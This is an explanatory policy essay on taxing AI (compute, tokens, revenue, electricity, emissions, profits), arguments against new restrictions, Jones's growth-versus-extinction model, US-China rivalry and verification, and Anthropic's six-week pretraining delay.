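One advantage of a tax over liability is that it can prevent a bad release even if the developer thinks its system is harmless. Guerreiro and colleagues showed this in the 2025 version of their paper for a tax charged in advance and based on the regulator's estimate of the harm. A tax works less well for deciding how many people should take part in a test, because the ideal tax would depend on the developer's private beliefs, and a developer could lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it was.

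### What the proposals would tax

Most real proposals tax something easier to count than harm. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options that range from a fee on data centers' water to legal personhood for AI. They fall mainly on six things that a government could measure:

| Tax on | Harm it tracks | Who probably pays in the end | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Roughly, the danger from more capable models | AI customers, cloud companies and chipmakers | Compute abroad or use more efficient methods |
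| Tokens | No particular harm, though it grows with use | AI customers | Redefine a token or run a free model on private computers |
| AI revenue | No particular harm, though it grows with sales | AI customers and shareholders | Sell AI as part of another product |
| Electricity | Strain on the grid and, loosely, pollution | Data center owners and their customers | Move abroad or use less power |
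| Emissions | Climate damage and illness | Data center owners and their customers | Move to an untaxed place or use cleaner power |
| Profits | None | Mostly shareholders | Shift profits to a low-tax country |

Some of these responses are what the government wants. A data center that switches to cleaner power pays less emissions tax because it does less harm, but one that moves its turbines to another country may do just as much damage to the climate. It can also be acceptable for customers to end up paying the tax. Faivre and Cen point out that higher prices reduce demand for the harmful activity, which is partly how a corrective tax works.

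Computing power is probably the best of the six for tracking catastrophic risk, because developers usually need a lot of it to train a dangerous model, though the link weakens as methods improve. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which disputes that AI is shifting income from workers to owners. An economics newsletter, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, calls the tax "about as bad as a tax can be" by the usual standards of public finance, but accepts that it might suit someone who wants less AI. Those standards mainly favor raising money without reducing output, but it may be worthwhile to reduce output that does more harm than good.

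Tokens are the chunks of text, often a short word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. They are a poor measure of harm, since dangerous code can be shorter than a harmless essay. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that a provider can redefine what counts as a token. Under a fixed tax per token, a company could halve its bill by making each token twice as long.

A tax set as a percentage of the price is harder to manipulate in this way. The paper *Position* (2026) proposes a token tax of this kind, which would add, for example, 10 cents to a $1 bill. The company that rents out the computers would confirm the amount and report it to the government. The tax would go to the country where people use the tokens, so a country without data centers would still get revenue, and moving the computers abroad would not avoid the tax.

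Dario Amodei's "token tax" is a tax on revenue. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he suggested that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models should go to the government, which would redistribute it. At that rate, OpenAI would have owed $600 million on its annualised revenue of $20 billion in 2025. Axios thought the tax could eventually raise trillions of dollars, but raising $1 trillion would take about $33 trillion in AI revenue, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei favoured a progressive tax that might target AI companies' outsize profits.

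At present, a profits tax would raise little from the developers. Ramzanali wrote in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were unprofitable and so paid no federal corporate income tax. A profits tax would also do little to reduce harm. A company that makes $3 billion in profit while doing $5 billion of damage would still keep $2.4 billion after a 20% tax, and the tax would give it no reason to do less damage.

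Electricity is easy to measure, and Virginia has already approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' use of it. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a national tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers above 1 megawatt. A one-gigawatt data center that ran at full power all year would owe about $88 million. Building it and filling it with chips costs tens of billions of dollars, so the tax would probably stop few projects.

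The flat rate also doesn't reflect how much each power source pollutes. A gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per thousand kilowatt-hours. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage at about $190 a ton, or nearly 8 cents per kilowatt-hour from gas. Wind power causes almost none of this damage, yet Salinas's tax would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for both. A carbon price would be more accurate and could cover every industry, since a ton from a data center does the same damage as a ton from a steelworks. The harm from smog is more local, so a tax on it should be higher next to a school than in a desert.

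Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, about half the projected cost of Texas's tax exemption for data center equipment. Governments could start by ending such subsidies, which would require no estimate of the harm. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wants to end several federal tax breaks for data centers and tax their operators' receipts. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute also wants to end the subsidies, according to Leddy, and thinks companies will build data centers without them. The Tax Foundation, a research group that wants the tax code to treat investments alike, objects to singling out data centers and says Wyden's plan could send them overseas.

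Taxes also have a political advantage over other AI laws. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The president can still veto the bill, and Senate rules make it hard to include measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Those rules favour taxes that raise a lot of money over taxes that mainly prevent harm.

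### Correcting harm or raising money

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are asking which tax they want before deciding what it should achieve. The goal matters because a corrective tax can succeed while raising very little. If a $30 tax persuaded a company to buy filters that removed all the harm, the neighbours would benefit, but the tax would raise nothing for a retraining fund that depended on it.

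Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, focus on raising revenue and leave correcting harms to other work. Like Huq, they worry that governments would lose wage-tax revenue if machines did most jobs. In the first stage of such a change, people would still account for most consumption, so they would rely mainly on taxing it. They would tax tokens people buy for personal use but exempt those businesses use in production. Taxing business use would make production less efficient, and a tax on computers or robots would discourage investment.

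Exempting businesses shows how far the tax's two purposes, raising revenue and discouraging harm, can conflict. Businesses replace workers when they use AI in production, so a token tax that exempts businesses might help pay for unemployment benefits but would do nothing to discourage layoffs. A pollution tax shouldn't exempt businesses either, because turbines do the same damage whoever uses the computers they power.

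Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish the normal return on an investment from economic rents, which are returns above what investors need to invest. Suppose investors will build a data center for a return of 8% and it earns 20%. They would still build it if the extra 12 percentage points were taxed, but not if a tax left them with less than 8%. In practice, it is hard to tell rents from a reward for taking risks, because a 20% return on one project may be needed to make up for similar projects that failed.

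Korinek and Lockwood's second stage is much more speculative. If autonomous AI systems produced most wealth and used much of it for their own purposes, a tax on human consumption would miss a growing share of the economy. They would then tax the systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4% a year.

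Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax tokens at a rate linked to national unemployment and put the money into job programmes, including housing construction, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Linking the tax rate to unemployment makes sense as insurance, because the programmes would get more money when more people needed work. But it would do little to deter layoffs, because one employer's decisions hardly affect national unemployment and every AI user shares the higher tax. The rate could also rise in a recession that AI did not cause.

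There may still be a case for a corrective tax on automation, even though most job losses work through prices. Faivre and Cen cite Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that mass layoffs also hurt other businesses because laid-off workers spend less. Korinek and Lockwood mention the argument that a tax could also steer companies towards AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Such a tax would stop working if AI made most human labour nearly worthless, because there would be little left to protect.

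A government could take shares in AI companies, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposes, and avoid having to choose a tax base. Korinek and Lockwood like how this handles uncertainty, since the shares would pay little if AI stalled and a lot if it transformed the economy. But public ownership doesn't make a company pay for its pollution, and it gives the government a financial interest in the company's success.

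### Harms without a price

Many of AI's harms are hard to measure. Faivre and Cen consider loss of privacy and discrimination poor candidates for a tax, partly because these harms violate people's rights. Even for electricity, it can be hard to separate AI's share from the rest of a data center's use.

A rough estimate of harm is often good enough to set a tax when each unit taxed does about the same harm. The government can start with a low tax and raise it as evidence improves. Catastrophic risk is much harder to price, for the same reason that Weil's punitive damages would be hard to set. If one expert put the chance of $1 trillion in damage at one in a thousand and another put it at one in a million, a tax equal to the expected damage would be $1 billion by the first estimate and $1 million by the second. A developer might cancel the release over the higher bill and barely notice the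 lower one. Averaging the two estimates wouldn't settle which expert was right.

A tax could at least pay for better estimates. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Salinas's tax would raise that much in about two days.

### When payment becomes permission

A tax lets a company continue causing harm as long as it pays. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini arranged for six Israeli day-care centers to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as the price of a service instead of a penalty. They continued to come late after the fines ended.

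This objection is weak for electricity use, since companies should be able to buy power if they pay its full cost. It is much stronger when a project threatens people's lives or rights, because a payment to the Treasury doesn't give a child in Southaven cleaner air. Salinas suggests spending the revenue from her tax on things like public lands and affordable housing, which may be far from the data center being taxed. A government that depends on the revenue may also become reluctant to stop the harmful activity.

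Keeping legal limits alongside the tax can reduce these problems. A data center could pay for each ton of pollution it emits within its permit and still face a lawsuit if it exceeded the permit. Under the same approach, a developer could pay for the ordinary costs of computing but could not buy the right to release a model that had failed a safety test.

### AI's unpriced benefits

The same theory that supports taxing harm also supports subsidising benefits that companies can't charge for. Pigou's examples included knowledge that spreads to other people. If each unit of computing in the example also gave outsiders $10 of benefit, the right tax would fall from $30 to $20, and the company would run 60 units. If the benefit were $40, the government should pay the company $10 a unit, and the company would run 90 units.

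AI could bring very large benefits to people other than its developers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War. Competitors copy new ideas, and customers get much of the value through lower prices. If AI follows that pattern, developers may invest too little in useful research even while they build too many data centers.

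The case for a subsidy rests on benefits to people other than the buyer, such as patients who gain from a discovery that its inventor couldn't patent. A customer who pays $20 for a service worth $100 to them already has enough reason to buy it, so that gain doesn't by itself justify a subsidy.

The case for taxing pollution holds even if benefits of that kind are large. A subsidy for all computing would reward a company that generated spam as much as one that designed medicines, and it would give neither a reason to install cleaner turbines. Governments can't easily predict which research will help outsiders, so some support may have to be broad, as it is for basic science. They can fund research or give scientists computing time and still charge the owner of a gas turbine for its emissions.

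## The case for continuing development without new restrictions

Someone can expect the AI boom to end badly and still want no new rules. The Arizona columnist Robert Robb, who says he doesn't use AI, thinks in *Thoughts from an AI skeptic* that many investors will be disappointed because the fifth-best AI system will do most office work well enough. He would let governments write rules as specific problems appear, since he doubts that anyone can balance safety against innovation in the abstract. Others oppose new rules because they expect AI to do a great deal of good. Both groups would mostly rely on existing laws rather than require testing before release or tax models for the harm they might do.

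### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2016) argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking officials first. He would require anyone who wants to stop an invention in advance to make "a compelling case" that it will do serious harm, whereas the strict precautionary principle would require the inventor to prove that it was safe. Thierer calls his rule a default and accepts that precaution may sometimes be necessary if rigorous cost-benefit analysis supports it.

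The burden of proof matters most when nobody has good evidence. Thierer's rule puts that burden on critics, which is awkward for frontier AI because only the developers can read the logs that critics would need to make their case. Requiring companies to report incidents would help, but that would be a new restriction, though a light one.

Delaying AI development can also harm people. If AI helped researchers find a drag that saved 50,000 lives a year, a two-year delay would lead to 100,000 more deaths. Nobody could tell which deaths the delay had caused, so officials who held up the drug would face less anger than officials who approved a dangerous one, and would tend to be too cautious. The argument applies less directly to a limit on training new models, because people could go on using the existing ones. If AI spreads as slowly as *AI as Normal Technology* predicts, a training run that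 starts six weeks late may not delay many cures by six weeks.

Early rules also tend to rest on poor forecasts. One of Thierer's examples is 23andMe, which sold a $99 genetic test. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration ordered the company to stop marketing the test's health information, partly because customers might act on wrong results. The company's worst scandal came ten years later, when hackers took personal data about 6.9 million customers. This supports Thierer, because the regulator had guarded against a different danger. But those customers couldn't make their data private again, which is a problem for anyone who wants to deal with harm only after it happens.

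Forecasts about work have a poor record as well. In the R Street Institute's *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn't*, Thierer, who now works at that free-market think tank, collects headlines about the end of work, including "A World Without Work" (*The Atlantic*, 2015). But sceptics have also forecast badly, as Zitron did about the models' progress, and a decision to wait depends on a forecast too.

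Existing law already applies to many uses of AI. Fraud is illegal whether or not it involves a chatbot, and neither the authors who sued Anthropic nor the NAACP in Southaven needed an AI statute. But most of these laws work best after someone has suffered an identifiable harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei disagreeing that liability alone can ensure safety.

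Investors who back a useless data center lose their money even if no one in government identifies the mistake. The risk of loss discourages bad investments only if investors don't expect the government to rescue them, so Robb opposes bailouts. He also opposes giving the government shares in AI companies, which he thinks would make a bailout much more likely. But the risk of loss won't make investors abandon a profitable data center because its turbines pollute.

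In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attack a bill that includes prison sentences of up to 20 years and a pause with no fixed end. They call the projected $10.3 trillion of AI investment one of the largest private building programmes since the railroads, and say it has already contributed meaningfully to American growth. But construction counts towards GDP when it happens, whether or not anyone ever needs the building, so the size of the investment doesn't show that it will pay off.

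The faults of the most drastic bill in Congress don't show that lighter rules are wrong, though Thierer objects to many of those too. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), he warns that a growing patchwork of state laws will burden small companies and endanger open-source AI. This concern is reasonable for laws on chatbots or pricing, which can apply to businesses of any size, but weaker for the frontier laws in California and New York, which mostly don't apply to small developers.

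### Bubbles that leave something useful

Even a foolish boom may leave society better off. The economist Carlota Perez described how in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), which divides each technological revolution into two periods:

1. During installation, which lasts two or three decades, financiers pour money into a new technology and its infrastructure. Their hopes eventually outrun what the investments can earn, and a bubble forms and bursts.
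2. During deployment, after the crash, businesses use the infrastructure to spread the technology through the rest of the economy, and many more people benefit.

Perez's work is awkward for opponents of regulation to cite, because she thinks deployment depends on new institutions. In her account, mass production brought broad prosperity only after the crash of 1929 led governments to regulate finance and build welfare states.

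In *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots* (November 2025), the Berkeley economist Brad DeLong expects AI's infrastructure and capabilities to survive even if many investors lose money, and expects users to gain more than most producers. He quotes the economist William Janeway, who observes that the companies behind earlier infrastructure went bust, "yet no one tore up the railroad tracks". But DeLong thinks the AI boom only half resembles earlier productive bubbles, partly because near-monopolies are investing huge sums to defend their positions and some enthusiasts have almost religious hopes for the technology. He also thinks the outcome depends on policy towards competition, energy and data, so he isn't arguing for leaving the industry alone.

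Britain's railway mania of the 1840s fits the pattern. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, but the network roughly tripled between 1843 and 1850, and trains still use many of the routes. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and for years most of the fiber carried no traffic. Other companies later bought capacity cheaply, which helped make services such as streaming video possible. Buried fiber deteriorates slowly, and engineers can make an old cable carry more data by replacing the equipment at each end.

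Owners can't hold AI chips for later demand in the same way. In a $50 billion data center, for example, $30 billion might go to chips and $20 billion to the building, cooling and power. If the chips lose a third of their value each year, they will be worth about $8.9 billion after three years and $2.6 billion after six. They may still work, but newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, and eventually the revenue from an old chip won't cover the cost of its power. A crash might postpone that point, because chipmakers that had lost their customers would probably develop new designs more slowly.

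| What would remain after a crash | How long it stays useful | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines and substations | Decades | Other electricity customers, if any are nearby |
| Buildings and cooling systems | Decades, with upgrades | Owners of newer chips |
| AI chips | Several years | Universities and small companies, at low prices |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | Indefinitely, though better ones replace them | Anyone with enough computing power |
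| Closed models | The same | Whoever buys them from the bankrupt developer |
| Published methods and proofs | Permanently | Anyone |

Spare power lines might help lower household bills, as utilities hope, but a substation built for one remote data center may have no other user. The closed models are more worrying, because creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might have weaker safeguards than the developer did.

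All of this is a good reason to let investors build things that may fail, but not to excuse them from paying for a data center's power lines. The lines would be just as useful after a failure if the investors had paid for them.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), uses a model with much larger benefits and dangers to ask when society should stop using AI. In the model, consumption grows by 10% a year with AI, about five times as fast as American living standards have grown over the past 150 years, but each year of use also brings a small chance of human extinction. If people survive, they keep their higher consumption forever. For simplicity, the model assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

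Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate g is at least δ × v, where δ is the yearly chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6.

If the danger is 2%, it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, while growth adds only 10%, so society should stop immediately. If the danger is 1%, the equivalent loss is 6%, so society should continue. But people have more to lose as they get richer, so the same 1% danger becomes equivalent to a larger loss, and society should stop when that loss reaches 10%.

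How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, so all the later doublings together add no more than the first. These are the results for a 1% yearly risk:

| γ | Years of AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total chance of extinction |
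|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The row for γ = 1.5 applies Jones's formula to the value that Splitting Infinity's *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* gives for people's measured preferences. Jones says the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", so the table isn't a recommendation. It does show how easily a confident answer could be wrong, because when γ is 1, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from 40 years of AI to none.

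In a second version of the model, society faces the risk of extinction only once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and average lifespans either stay the same or double. The table shows the largest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives double | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives double |
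|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth barely changes the answer, because people soon have most of the benefit they can get from money. Longer lives change it greatly, because extra years don't lose their value in the same way.

Caring more about the future, which means using a lower discount rate, strengthens both effects. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double. The 91% comes partly from assuming a constant birth rate, which means longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In an example with a fixed number of births, Jones gets a limit of 50%.

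People with different incomes would also choose differently. Under Jones's formula, when γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2%, an American with average consumption should stop at once, while someone who consumes half as much should continue until their consumption has risen by 71%. A rich country that decided to stop or continue would be making the decision for both.

Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. He also acknowledges that it leaves out the possibility that safety work could reduce the risk while society waits. In a 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk could be justified even without counting the benefits to future generations.

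Governments can delay AI development by a year without stopping it permanently. If AI would halve a yearly death rate of 1%, as Jones assumes in the optimistic case, a year's delay would mean extra deaths equal to 0.5% of the population, or about 40 million people worldwide. Ignoring lost growth and future generations, the delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Opponents of a delay therefore need to show not only that AI's benefits would be large, but also that a year of safety work would reduce the risk by less than that.

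### The rivalry argument

Jones's model has a single decision-maker, but if one company or country stops using AI, another can continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Mark Dalton argues in the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) that American fear of open-source AI is already causing the United States to lose ground to China.

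Companies use the same argument about each other. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reasoned that if Anthropic thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well when it leads and only 60% when a rival does, it will expect dropping out alone to make things worse. But every company can believe this about itself. If three do, all three will race, and the speed of the race may make 80% too optimistic.

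Suppose two countries would each like to lead in AI but would both rather slow down together than race. If neither can see what the other is doing, each will race for fear of falling behind. Rivalry is therefore a good reason not to stop alone, but it also gives both countries a reason to seek a verifiable agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications, and inspectors would verify compliance because the two governments don't trust each other.

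The history of arms control suggests that verification matters a great deal. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites while both countries destroyed the weapons. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret program. Large training runs, like missiles, are hard to hide because they need enormous data centers. Research into better methods is much easier to conceal. As those methods improve, developers may need fewer chips to train a dangerous model, which would leave inspectors with more and smaller sites to find.

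An agreement also has little appeal for a government that thinks it can win safely and dominate its rivals afterwards. Mowshowitz says the United States has other ways to restrain China, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions in the meantime. Tighter chip export controls might preserve that lead, though they could make China less willing to negotiate.

Even a strong supporter of slowing down accepts the rivalry argument as a last resort. Eli Lifland is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress and wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious,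 and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

### Anthropic's delay

A company can also slow itself down without a treaty or law. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the files that contain a trained model.

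The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These fixes show the time was useful, but they also raise doubts about how secure the systems were before. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, Amodei says in an extract in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

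As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work on making later models more powerful. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. The aim is to stop each new model from immediately helping to build a better one. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much time these measures would gain:

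| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up as AI research speeds up | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying the training run gains so little because Anthropic's staff can continue other research and improve their methods in the meantime. The model they start training in January may therefore be better than the one they would have started in November. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, and all these figures are highly uncertain.

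Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead, but if the forecasters are roughly right, Anthropic gave up far less of its lead than that, and the delay involved so little restraint that it is weak evidence that a company can exercise serious restraint without much harm to its position. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed.

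Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic really slowed down. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and was moving its computers to a later stage of training, as it might have done anyway. METR's evaluators might be able to find out, but Anthropic could redact the details. Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes.

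Amodei proposes a law to govern the pace of frontier development instead of relying on voluntary delays. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and set a waiting period. This goes well beyond *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for tools that could slow development later. Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but would rather block training or deployment until safeguards catch up, since this rewards companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power because blocking a model requires judging how dangerous it is, and he thinks the science of assessing those risks is too immature to avoid disputes. A regulator could measure computing power more easily, but the limit would slow careful and careless companies alike.
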